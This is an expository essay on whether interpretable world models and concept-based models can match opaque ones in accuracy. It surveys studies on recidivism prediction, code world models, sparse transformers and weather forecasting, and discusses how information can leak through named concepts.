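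A readable model can have drawbacks other than lower accuracy. It may match an opaque model's accuracy but need far more computation, or it may depend on people to supply knowledge that the opaque model learns from data. Help from people is easy to overlook. If researchers give a readable model the rules of a game and make an opaque one learn them from observations, the readable model should predict better, but that result reveals little about the drawbacks of readability.

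### Tables of data

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that developers should build models people can understand, instead of using a black box and explaining it afterwards. Rudin also denied that this usually reduces accuracy. On structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning), simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data carefully.

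Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that uses more than 130 pieces of information and helps some American courts estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin's alternative predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and predicts no arrest for everybody else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports a similar result for a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The formula was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

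Rudin's explanation is that a limited dataset usually allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. A readable model can even be more accurate, because analysts who understand its mistakes can correct the data and try again. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, gives an example of how a black box can go wrong. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's black box, which rated the air as good when several other models rated it as dangerous. For high-stakes decisions, the paper recommends always aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box. That is sensible advice, but such a model may not exist.

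A later comparison supports Rudin on tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. An additive model calculates a separate effect for each input and adds the effects, so people can plot and inspect each one. The team found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

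These are favourable cases for readable models. Each defendant's history had already been summarised as a number of previous offences, a human concept, before any modelling began, whereas a video frame comes only as pixels. Reoffending is also very hard to predict, and if every method gets about a third of cases wrong, there may be little pattern left for a complicated model to use. A robot's world model has to predict things that follow much stronger patterns, often from raw images and many steps ahead.

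### How a language model writes a world model

The physicist's rule for the falling ball fits in two lines of code. For a more complicated environment, a language model can write the program. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), the program takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. It counts as correct if it reproduces every transition in the recorded data.

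Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchWorld*, applied the idea to seven environments that an agent sees only as text. They include mazes, household chores and an online shop. The method works like this:

1. An agent acts in the environment, and the system records the text before each action, the action itself and the text that follows.
2. The system picks up to 60 contrasting examples, so that the language model sees each kind of action both succeed and fail.
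3. The language model writes a complete Python program. It chooses what the program should keep track of, such as the contents of a drawer, and writes rules for how actions change those things and how to describe the result.
4. The system replays recorded episodes through the program and lists every mismatch. In one maze, for example, the program forgot which walls were visible whenever a wall blocked a move.
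5. The language model receives the program, a summary of what went wrong and up to 16 of the mismatches, and writes a replacement.
6. The system accepts the replacement only if it makes fewer or less serious errors on a separate set of episodes. It repeats the last few steps until no errors remain, no candidate improves on the program, or the budget runs out.

The separate episodes are necessary because a program that simply listed its examples would reproduce them perfectly and be easy to read, but would be useless in any new situation. Even with this check, several programs may fit the recordings equally well, just as both rules for huskies fitted the photographs.

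Writing a program with the team's main language model took about 452,000 tokens (pieces of text) on average, but the finished program runs without a language model. Asking a language model to predict the results of possible actions took about 64,000 tokens per task, so writing a program uses fewer tokens in total after roughly seven tasks.

### Games with written rules

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write a program simulating a game from its written rules and recordings of a few games played at random. The language model revised the program until it passed every automatic test made from the recordings or the budget ran out. A conventional search program then used the code to look ahead and choose moves. This player was tested on ten games, including four invented for the study, and did at least as well as Gemini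 2.5 Pro in nine.

In card games, the player also has to guess the cards it can't see, so the language model wrote a second program that proposes hidden cards consistent with everything the player has observed. The recordings revealed every player's cards in the easier version of the experiment but not in the harder one, where the team could test only whether the two programs together reproduced what the player had seen. A program that passes this test may still represent the hidden cards wrongly.

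Gemini chose its moves directly, so the comparison was between an opaque player and a readable model with a powerful search. It doesn't show how an opaque world model would have done with the same search. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) at least used the same language model on both sides. At Connect Four, the language model using a search and a program it had written beat the same language model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1. The language-model calls for all the paper's experiments cost about $2.

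As that paper's title suggests, a program can pass every prediction test and still lose. Recordings of random play rarely contain the positions that strong players reach, so the tests can miss mistakes about those positions, and the search may exploit them, as in Skalse's chess example. Giving the language model written rules reduces this danger, but then the model mainly has to translate them into code, and nobody has written such rules for most of the world.

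### Working out the rules from one life

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) removed the written rules. Its system, OneLife, plays a single episode of a survival game with zombies, trees and tools, and a language model then writes many small laws to explain what happened. Each law has a condition and an effect. For example, a law might apply whenever a zombie is near the player and give the probability of each place the zombie could move to.

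If several laws make predictions about the same thing, OneLife combines them:

P(v) ∝ p₁(v)^θ₁ × p₂(v)^θ₂ × …

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to outcome v, and θᵢ is the law's weight. People can read each law and see how much it counts. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of approaching the player and a 20% chance of retreating, while another gives 30% and 70%. With a weight of 1 for each law, the products are 0.24 for approaching and 0.14 for retreating, so the combined chance of approaching is about 63%. If the second law predicts badly over the whole episode, training reduces its weight towards zero and the combined chance moves towards 80%.

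The researchers tested OneLife by asking it to rank 7 to 11 candidate next states, which included the true one and several impossible ones. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for an earlier method of weighting the laws and 8.5% for random ranking. It did better at comparing plans. In each of three tests, it correctly chose between two strategies, such as making a sword before fighting zombies or fighting at once, though guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

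OneLife didn't have to discover what the world contains, because the researchers rebuilt the game to list every object and all its properties. They also told the exploring agent to expect hostile creatures and craftable tools. Even with this help, the model usually failed to recognise what would happen next. The study didn't include a neural world model, so it can't show whether an opaque model would have learned more from a single episode.

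### A program against a neural network

*PatchWorld* compares its programs with an opaque model, a language model with 4 billion parameters that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned on recorded episodes from the same environments. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 according to how many words it shared with the real text. The fine-tuned model scored 0.85 on average and the best programs 0.70, a clear loss of accuracy. The programs still beat a language model more than 100 times larger than the fine-tuned one, which scored 0.64 when given only three examples.

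The order reversed when an agent used the predictions to choose between actions: it completed 76.4% of its tasks with a program and 63.5% with the fine-tuned neural model. Differences in wording can change the prediction score a lot while barely affecting the agent's decision. For example, a program may describe a shop's page badly but still correctly predict that the agent can't make an item because it lacks the materials.

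But an agent with no world model completed 74.4%. The program's two-point lead over that agent comes entirely from the mazes, where every score is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests there were very few test mazes. Without the mazes, the average is 72.4% with the program, 72.9% with no world model and 60.2% with the neural model, so the program still leads the neural model. The readable model's lower accuracy therefore did not harm the agent's decisions, but there is little sign that the model improved them.

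The programs may fall further behind when more data are available. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, cites an experiment in which fine-tuned language models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in two of these environments. The experimenters had collected 40,000 to 70,000 recordings for each environment.

*PatchWorld* did not specify which variables the language model should use. But its environments produce descriptions in English, so words such as "drawer" and "closed" were available from the start, whereas a robot's camera produces unlabeled images.

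### World models that start from images

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, October 2026) describes a neurosymbolic system, which combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. People supplied the names of all the objects in two simple games and every rule about how the objects behave, and the network learned only to recognise the objects in pictures. The training labels didn't cover individual pictures, only whether certain events happened at any point in an episode, such as the player reaching the goal or stepping on lava.

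The rules made up for the missing labels. For example, if the player tries to move right and stays in the same place, the square on the right must contain a wall or a closed door. The network learned to recognise objects almost perfectly, even from 50 episodes, by classifying them in a way that never broke the rules.

A simple detector trained on the opaque model's internal state could also identify the objects in a single picture. But the opaque model's predictions got worse the further ahead they went, especially when it was trained on few episodes. The readable model applied the correct rules at every step and stayed accurate. In one test, the researchers changed a door so that it kept opening and closing, and gave the readable model the new rule without retraining it. The readable model solved 94.9% of the puzzles, compared with 7.2% for the opaque model.

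That shows one advantage of readable models, which is that people can edit them. It isn't a fair comparison of how well the models learn, because nobody could give the opaque model the new rule and it had no chance to learn it. Andreoni and colleagues describe their complete knowledge of the rules as a limitation. Their games also had no chance events or hidden information.

In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) gave their model only the form of the equations of motion for a pole balancing on a cart, a lunar lander and a small racing car, without constants such as mass or friction. For the falling ball, the model would get the physicist's rule without the value of g. The network would have to read the height from the video and find the value of g that makes its forecasts match what happens.

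The model also received rough labels for the physical quantities. If the ball's height can vary by 20 metres, a label at the noisiest setting would place it within a band 2 metres wide. With 60,000 recordings for each system, the readable model predicted motion over 30 steps more accurately than two standard neural networks of similar size. In the two simulations with known constants, it also recovered values close to the true ones.

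The network's design also mattered. The best version usually learned to compress images first and then, in a separate stage, to extract physical quantities from the compressed images. A single network has to keep enough visual detail to redraw the picture while ignoring that detail to find the car's position. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends dividing a model's internal state by the physical role of each part.

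In these experiments the readable models were more accurate than the standard networks, because the supplied equations ruled out motions that can't happen. The standard networks had to learn the form of the equations from data. Badly wrong equations could make a model less accurate, although an approximate description of steering was good enough for the racing car.

In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave their system neither names nor equations. The system takes two pictures, such as an apple on a tree and the same apple on the ground, and searches for a short sequence of operations that turns the first into the second. It learns the operations itself and reuses them to explain new pairs. The result is an explicit program, but its operations are numbered symbols with no meaning fixed in advance. People would have to work out that one symbol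 means "move down", much as Chen and colleagues tried to name the hidden variables of the double pendulum.

### A language model with most of its connections removed

OpenAI researchers have tried to make a network readable without telling it which concepts to use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights (the strengths of the connections) to be zero. In an ordinary, dense network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes part in many overlapping computations that are very hard to follow.

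After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron had very few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

The team measured readability with 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They froze every other part of the network at its average activity, so it carried no information about the particular example. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

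The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Because a very long list would dilute the average, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

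Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the gap, but they think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the ability of the leading models.

If the total number of weights stays fixed, removing more connections makes the circuits simpler and the model less capable. At least in small models, the researchers could make the circuits simpler and the model more capable by enlarging the network while keeping the same number of active weights. A larger network has more possible places for its connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. The researchers had not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of active weights.

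The researchers spent about a day understanding each of three small circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. More complicated behaviour would produce much larger circuits, and they accept that capable models may do some things in ways that no simple description can capture.

A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that people could individually interpret a substantial fraction of the active weights, far more than in dense models. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. That is fair, but if only one weight in 1,000 is active, 99.9% of the network counts as interpretable because of the zeros alone, so the figure for active weights is more informative.

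Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping a dense model and training a sparse one to imitate its computation layer by layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the corresponding change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. This approach might let developers use an efficient opaque model and study a readable copy, perhaps only for behaviour that worries them, such as deception. They would need to show that the copy works like the original.

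### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasting offers a comparison on a far larger scale. A conventional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a grid and applies equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in short time steps. Scientists use approximate formulas for clouds and other things smaller than a grid square, and adjust these formulas to improve the forecasts. No one could follow a whole forecast by hand, but scientists know what every number in the grid stands for and can examine any part of the model.

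A learned forecast starts with the same kinds of measurement as a physics-based one and predicts the same quantities, but a neural network calculates how those quantities change. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared Google DeepMind's GraphCast with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 1,380 combinations of quantity, altitude and time ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them.

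The European Centre put its learned model, AIFS, into regular operation in February 2025. It reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about 1,000 times less energy to produce a forecast. The physics-based models use equations that people can read, but they are slower and, on many measures, less accurate, even after decades of work by specialists.

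The learned models still depend on the readable ones. They train on reconstructions of past weather, which scientists produce by combining observations with a physics-based model, and AIFS takes its starting conditions from a similar process. The European Centre still runs its physics-based forecast, which has a finer grid than AIFS. Learned forecasts can also be less accurate in the most dangerous weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*, found that the Centre's physics-based forecast did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A likely reason is that the physical equations still apply in unprecedented conditions, whereas a network has no examples of them to learn from.

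People can also trust learned weather forecasts for reasons that wouldn't apply to many other AI systems. The models' inputs and outputs are named quantities such as temperature and pressure, so only the steps in between are opaque. Thermometer readings also show within days whether a forecast was right, a check that the owners of the vault didn't have.

Hybrid models keep the equations where they work well. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that uses standard equations for large movements of air and a neural network for clouds and other small-scale processes. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the best learned models for up to ten days. The network receives named quantities and returns corrections to them, so scientists can see how much it changes them at each step, though not why. For weather,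 developers could give up only part of the readable model and still get most of the accuracy of a learned one.

### Where the cost is small, large or unknown

| Task | Readable and opaque models | Scores | Data or computation | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending (Dressel and Farid) | Two-variable formula; COMPAS | 67% correct; 65% correct | Records of about 7,000 defendants | Named columns |
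| Ten board and card games (Lehrach and colleagues) | Program with search; Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves | Program equal or better in nine games | A few random games each | Written rules |
| Seven text environments (Bai and colleagues) | Program; fine-tuned language model | Prediction 0.70 and 0.85; tasks completed 76.4% and 63.5% | 300,000 to 503,000 tokens to write each program | Descriptions in English |
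| Tracking moving objects 40 steps ahead in a grid game (Andreoni and colleagues) | Logical rules; neural world model | 1.00 and 0.86 from 3,200 episodes; 0.98 and 0.57 from 50 | About four times as many training steps for the neural model | All objects and rules |
| Motion from images (Mao and colleagues) | Equations with learned constants; standard neural networks | Lower error for the equations over 30 steps | 60,000 recordings per system | Quantities, rough labels and form of equations |
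| Predicting Python code (Gao and colleagues) | Sparse transformer; dense transformer | Equal accuracy, with circuits 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times more for the sparse model | No concepts |
| Global weather (European Centre) | Physics-based forecast; AIFS | AIFS better on many measures, by up to 20% | About 1,000 times less energy per forecast for AIFS | Named quantities for both; equations for the physics-based forecast |

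A human-understandable model can predict about as accurately as other models, or even better, when people already know the right variables and either the rules are short or the outcome is hard for any method to predict. These conditions hold for many tables of data, games with written rules and machines that obey known equations. They partly hold for some of the systems that Dalrymple hoped to make safe, such as electricity grids. A model that starts with the correct rules can also need much less data, because it doesn't have to learn them.

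A language model whose readable structure has to emerge from training loses a lot of predictive accuracy. Readable weather models also lose a substantial amount, because people know the variables and most of the physics, but a neural network approximates the rest better. In the table, readable models tend to do best where people supplied the most knowledge. The tasks are too different to prove a general rule, but a readable model's success in a game whose designers wrote down every rule is weak evidence that such a model would predict a hospital or a city well.

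None of these experiments produced a readable model that discovered its own concepts from raw images, matched an opaque model's accuracy and was shown to be understandable to people who hadn't built it. For open-ended systems, especially those that deal with people, this combination matters most. Better scores on games and simulators won't settle whether it is achievable, because the designers have already chosen what those worlds contain.

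A more decisive experiment would use a setting that nobody has reduced to rules, such as video and sensor recordings from a busy hospital ward. One team would train an opaque world model. A second and third would build readable ones, the second from concepts supplied by staff and the third from concepts proposed by an AI system. All three would have the same data and total budget, including the cost of people's time. The researchers would then compare how well each model predicted ordinary and rare events, and how good the plans made with it were.

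They would also have to test readability. Independent auditors could look for errors planted in each readable model, like the drone's wrong value of g, and predict what the model would do in new situations. Without this test, a million-line program with sensible variable names might pass as understandable.

Repeating the experiment with ten and a hundred times the data would show whether the gap grows, which matters more than any single score. If the readable models stayed a few per cent behind, many developers could accept the lower accuracy in exchange for a model they can audit. If the gap kept growing, Christiano and colleagues would be right that a readable predictor is uncompetitive in such settings, and developers would have to keep the opaque model and find another way to check it.

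## Whether the parts of a model keep the meanings their designers gave them

A readable format lets people see what a world model contains, but it does not guarantee that the contents mean what their labels suggest. A person or a language model chose the labels, while training or a search determined what each part does. For example, a part labeled "drawer: closed" may not track whether a drawer is closed, though an auditor who reads the label will assume it does.

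A wrong label can mislead an auditor, and it can also give an AI system the wrong goal. Ruthenis suggested that developers define a system's goal in terms of the variable "diamond". If that label were wrong, the system would protect the wrong thing.

### A computer inside the simulator

Thomas Kehrenberg, who writes about AI alignment, describes a thought experiment in which a readable format fails completely, and credits Vivek Hebbar with the main idea. Suppose designers search through all possible computer programs for one that predicts their observations. The program they find could take any form, so they probably couldn't read it. To prevent this, they require the part of the model that describes how the world changes to be a quantum-chemistry simulator, which calculates how atoms and molecules behave.

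The search can now choose only two things. One is the initial state, which specifies where all the particles start. The other is a bridging law, a rule that turns the simulated state into a predicted observation, such as a camera image. The bridging law is the same at every step, and the model receives no observations while it runs, so the initial state has to contain all the information it needs. (The thought experiment assumes enough computing power to simulate a planet atom by atom, and ignores the fact that quantum chemistry leaves out gravity.)

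The designers wrote the simulator, so they expect to understand its state. To find the diamonds, they can look for carbon atoms in the right kind of lattice.

But atoms can also form a computer. The search can arrange the simulated atoms into one, let the simulator run it, and choose a bridging law that reads predictions from its memory. The simulated computer can run a better world model than the simulator itself, for example one that tracks important objects closely and everything else roughly. If its predictions are more accurate, the search will select it. An auditor who looks for diamonds will then find only the parts of a computer. Each simulated atom obeys the equations of chemistry, but none stands for an atom in the real world. The model's information about diamonds is in the computer's software, which may be as hard to read as any neural network.

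The designers could forbid initial states that contain computers. Kehrenberg expects the search would then find another unintended solution, because few of the states that predict well seem likely to use the simulator as its designers meant. This is a guess about a search nobody can run. Ordinary training is a much weaker search, and in small systems the parts can keep their intended meanings. Mao and colleagues' cart and lander models, for instance, recovered roughly the true physical constants.

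A convolutional network, a common type of network for images, offers a stronger guarantee. It applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so if a dog moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response moves ten pixels too, except near the edges. Training can change what the filter detects, but it can't make the filter treat the left side of the picture differently from the right, because the network can't represent that difference. The quantum-chemistry simulator lacks this protection because it can represent almost anything. However, the convolutional network's guarantee covers only how the network applies the filter across the picture, not whether the filter detects dogs.

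### How information leaks through a named concept

Researchers have measured a milder form of the same problem in concept bottleneck models, which make predictions in two stages. The first stage scores an input, such as a photograph of a bird, from 0 to 1 on each concept in a list that people chose, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". The second stage predicts the species from those scores alone. A user can see the scores behind a prediction and correct them. If the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.2 but the wings are black, the user can change the score to 1 and the second stage will recalculate its prediction.

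Suppose the model has to tell gulls from terns, and the only concept on the list is "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the concept should be useless. But suppose the first stage gives every gull a score of 0.91 and every tern 0.97. A person reads both scores as yes. The second stage calculates

evidence for a tern = 100 × (score − 0.94)

which is −3 for a gull and +3 for a tern. The usual conversion turns these numbers into a 5% and a 95% probability that the bird is a tern. The model identifies both birds correctly, and its apparent reason in each case is that the bird has wings.

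Training can easily produce this result. A common training loss penalises a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. Lowering the gulls' score from 0.97 to 0.91 raises their penalty on the concept from 0.03 to 0.09. But the hidden signal lets the second stage stop guessing, which cuts its penalty from 0.69 to 0.05 per bird. Unless the trainers give the concept penalty far more weight, the model gets a lower total penalty by hiding the species in the score.

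Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Y is the species, C is the true value of the concept and Ĉ is the model's representation of it. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Every bird in the example has wings, so C gives no information about the species. If gulls and terns are equally common, Ĉ gives one bit, which is enough to tell them apart. A concept can also leak information about other concepts.

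Rounding the scores closes this channel. Both 0.91 and 0.97 become 1, so the second stage can no longer distinguish the birds and its accuracy falls to 50%. The first stage could still send a signal by giving gulls a score of 0 for wings, but anyone looking at the scores could then see that something was wrong.

High accuracy on the concepts does not rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male". To detect such cases, the paper compares how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the final answer, starting with the concepts that should matter least.

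*Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores four designs on two measures of leakage. A score of zero means the learned concepts carry no extra information.

| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

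The concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, which leaves more room for information other than the concept to leak in. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise argues that richer representations tend to leak more. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of features and concepts strongly affects leakage, mainly in synthetic data.

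The energy-based model has the best scores in the table because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concepts can be free of extra information and still explain nothing about the prediction, so a leakage score is useful only with evidence that the model relies on its concepts. The scores also come from a single training run of each design, so small differences between them mean little.

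### What it costs to stop the leak

Besides rounding the scores, developers can train the second stage on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use the difference between 0.91 and 0.97. They can also replace the scores with words. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), an existing AI model describes each image in several captions, and a separate classifier predicts the answer from the captions alone. The captioning model does not change while the classifier is trained, so it can't learn to hide the answer in its wording. The classifier may still rely on an accidental habit of the captioning model, such as describing gulls as "soaring", but people can read that word.

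If the list of concepts leaves out something important, closing the leak by any of these methods removes information that the model needs. *Chat-CBM* (2025), which also passes concepts on as words, acknowledges this limitation.

Espinosa Zarlenga measured the loss in accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs, using only 22 concepts. A model trained to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while another with 500 additional unnamed numbers in its bottleneck identified 73.3%. The two models were almost equally accurate on the named concepts.

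The second model stayed responsive to corrections because Espinosa Zarlenga repeatedly replaced its concept scores with the true values during training and penalised any wrong answers that followed. The model therefore learned to use the named concepts where they helped and the unnamed numbers for the rest. Without this penalty, some leaky designs almost stopped responding to users' corrections.

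Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign and argues that it need not make a model less interpretable. For each species, the leaky and non-leaky models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights. Two training runs of the non-leaky model shared an average of 4.5.

That comparison doesn't show that the named concepts decide the answer. If five named inputs each add 1 to a species' score and 500 unnamed ones each add 0.02, the unnamed inputs contribute twice as much in total. The gap of 26 percentage points also suggests that many correct answers depend on the unnamed inputs. The named concepts can give a faithful but incomplete explanation. That may be good enough for identifying birds, but it is less reassuring in a world model, where the unnamed inputs might represent the danger that the auditor is looking for.

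### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Several research groups have built concept bottlenecks into language models. The largest recent example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe using AI to extract more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and then label over a trillion tokens of training text with them.

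Just before the model chooses its next words, it splits its internal state into three parts:

state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has three unnamed concepts for every named one, plus a remainder that holds whatever the concepts fail to capture. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. To limit leakage, the team replaced the model's own estimates of the named concepts with the training labels at least half the time.

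Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. In their smaller experiments, adding the concepts had a small, roughly fixed effect on how performance improved with computation. OpenAI's sparse models required far more extra computation, but they were meant to make the whole network easier to follow. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that although people can read the concepts near Steerling-8B's output, the network that activates them remains opaque.

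Their headline measure of interpretability is also easy to misread because it includes unnamed concepts. About 88% of the model's prediction scores came from concepts, named or unnamed. Suppose a word gets 2 points from named concepts, 2.4 from unnamed concepts and 0.6 from the remainder. Concepts account for 88% of that score, but named concepts account for only 40%. The team tried removing the remainder, which would have raised the figure to 100%, but kept it because the model performed worse without it.

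Other tests give some evidence that the names are right. An AI judge rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept made more likely, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5. The researchers also strengthened individual concepts to see whether the model would write about them. On a scale from 0 to 2, the intended concept's presence in the text rose from 0.03 to 1.07, compared with 0.91 when they described the concept in the prompt instead. However, the text became less fluent, and about a third of the concepts never activated, no matter how much the researchers strengthened them. They attributed both problems to the lack of such interventions in training, and later added some to the training.

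Neither test would reveal a leak like the one in the bird example. Madsen and colleagues describe how a concept labelled "sports" might also encode gender. The words it promotes could all be about sport while small differences in its strength carried information about gender. The team also measured overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, which rose sharply in the last third of the main training run and later fell. This measurement could miss gender hidden inside "sports", because gender might not appear among the unnamed concepts.

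*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that trains a model to remove information about the named concepts from its unnamed channel. This stops that channel from duplicating the named one, but people still don't know what else it contains. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concepts at several layers of a language model instead of only near the output. The model learns these concepts itself, so people have to work out what they mean afterwards.

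### Why more data does not settle the meaning

Without labels, a model can fit the data perfectly using variables nobody intended, such as the sum and difference of height and velocity in the falling-ball example. Statisticians call latent variables unidentifiable when different choices of them give the same predictions for everything a learner could observe.

Suppose a set of sensor readings depends on two hidden quantities, temperature T and humidity M. They vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner could instead use

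A = (T + M)/√2 and B = (T − M)/√2

Like T and M, A and B are independent and follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anyone can rewrite a model based on T and M in terms of A and B without changing its predictions, so more readings would not help the learner choose between the two pairs. Infinitely many other mixtures would work just as well.

An extra assumption can make it possible to distinguish T and M from A and B. Suppose T and M can each only be −1 or +1, like the result of a coin toss, instead of following a bell curve. When T and M are equal, B is 0. When they differ, A is 0. Knowing A therefore reveals whether B is 0, so A and B are not independent. A learner that requires independent variables will reject them and recover T and M, although it can't determine which is which or which direction is positive.

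This method works if the sensors combine the hidden quantities linearly. If the sensors can mix them in any nonlinear way, independence isn't enough, and the learner needs other information. For example, an experimenter could turn on a heater that changes only the temperature. T would then change alone, while A and B would change together, which is a reason to prefer T and M. Developers can also supply the form of the physical equations, require variables to change smoothly over time, or label some examples. All of these methods rely on people's knowledge of the world, so the variables may be wrong if that knowledge is.

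Labels fix the meaning of a model's parts only as precisely as people apply them. A yes-or-no label for wings doesn't determine whether the model outputs 0.91 or 0.97. Labels also can't distinguish features that always occur together, like the huskies and the snow. Earlier research cited by Espinosa Zarlenga found that networks could predict concepts accurately while relying partly on irrelevant areas of the image.

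*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) offers a more hopeful result for language models. It assumes that hidden concepts, such as tense or sentiment, generate the text. Under further assumptions, the representations of a model trained to predict the next word are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those concepts. Researchers might then recover the concepts by undoing the mixture. But the paper defines the hidden variables as concepts people can understand, so its result can't show that a model's variables are understandable.

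### Whether a labelled diagram is more readable than a network

The alignment researcher John Wentworth applied the objection to logical and probabilistic models in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). One example is a diagram where the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand because of its labels, which the calculations don't use. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects a person's bedroom temperature and exercise, which both affect their sleep and therefore their work the next day. Replacing every label with a random string would leave the predictions unchanged but make the diagram hard to understand.

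Wentworth argues that interpretability means connecting a model's parts to things in the world. A node called "tree" therefore needs the same evidence as an unnamed neuron that seems to respond to trees. Wentworth sees an advantage in neural networks, because people won't assume they understand a list of unlabelled numbers.

The point about labels is right, but the essay's title is too strong. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the number of unlabelled parts matters. If a probabilistic model needs 5 parts for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is clearly easier to interpret, because people could turn on the sprinkler and see which of the five parts responds. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion parts, neither model is understandable in practice.

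Even good labels don't make a huge model readable as a whole. In a related discussion, one participant imagined an image classifier written as 5 million lines of Python. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work. A reader might understand every line and still miss a fault caused by two lines far apart, since the program contains about 12.5 trillion pairs of lines.

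Programmers divide large systems into modules that people can check separately. This works only if each module uses the others as their descriptions suggest. If a module that identifies birds relies on the difference between input values of 0.91 and 0.97, someone who reads those values only as "yes" or "no" will misunderstand what it does. Leakage matters more as models grow, because people depend more on short descriptions of parts they haven't read.

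Another participant in that discussion defended programs, arguing that they are easier to test, simplify and prove things about than neural networks because programs are discrete. The example was a network that had learned modular arithmetic, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, using a roundabout method based on waves. That method would be harder to follow than the obvious one even if it were written in Python with sensible names. On a 12-hour clock, a tester could run both versions on all 144 pairs of numbers, confirm that they always agree and keep the simpler one. The first participant replied that a real image classifier would have no such simple version, so rewriting it would make an incomprehensible program only slightly easier to understand.

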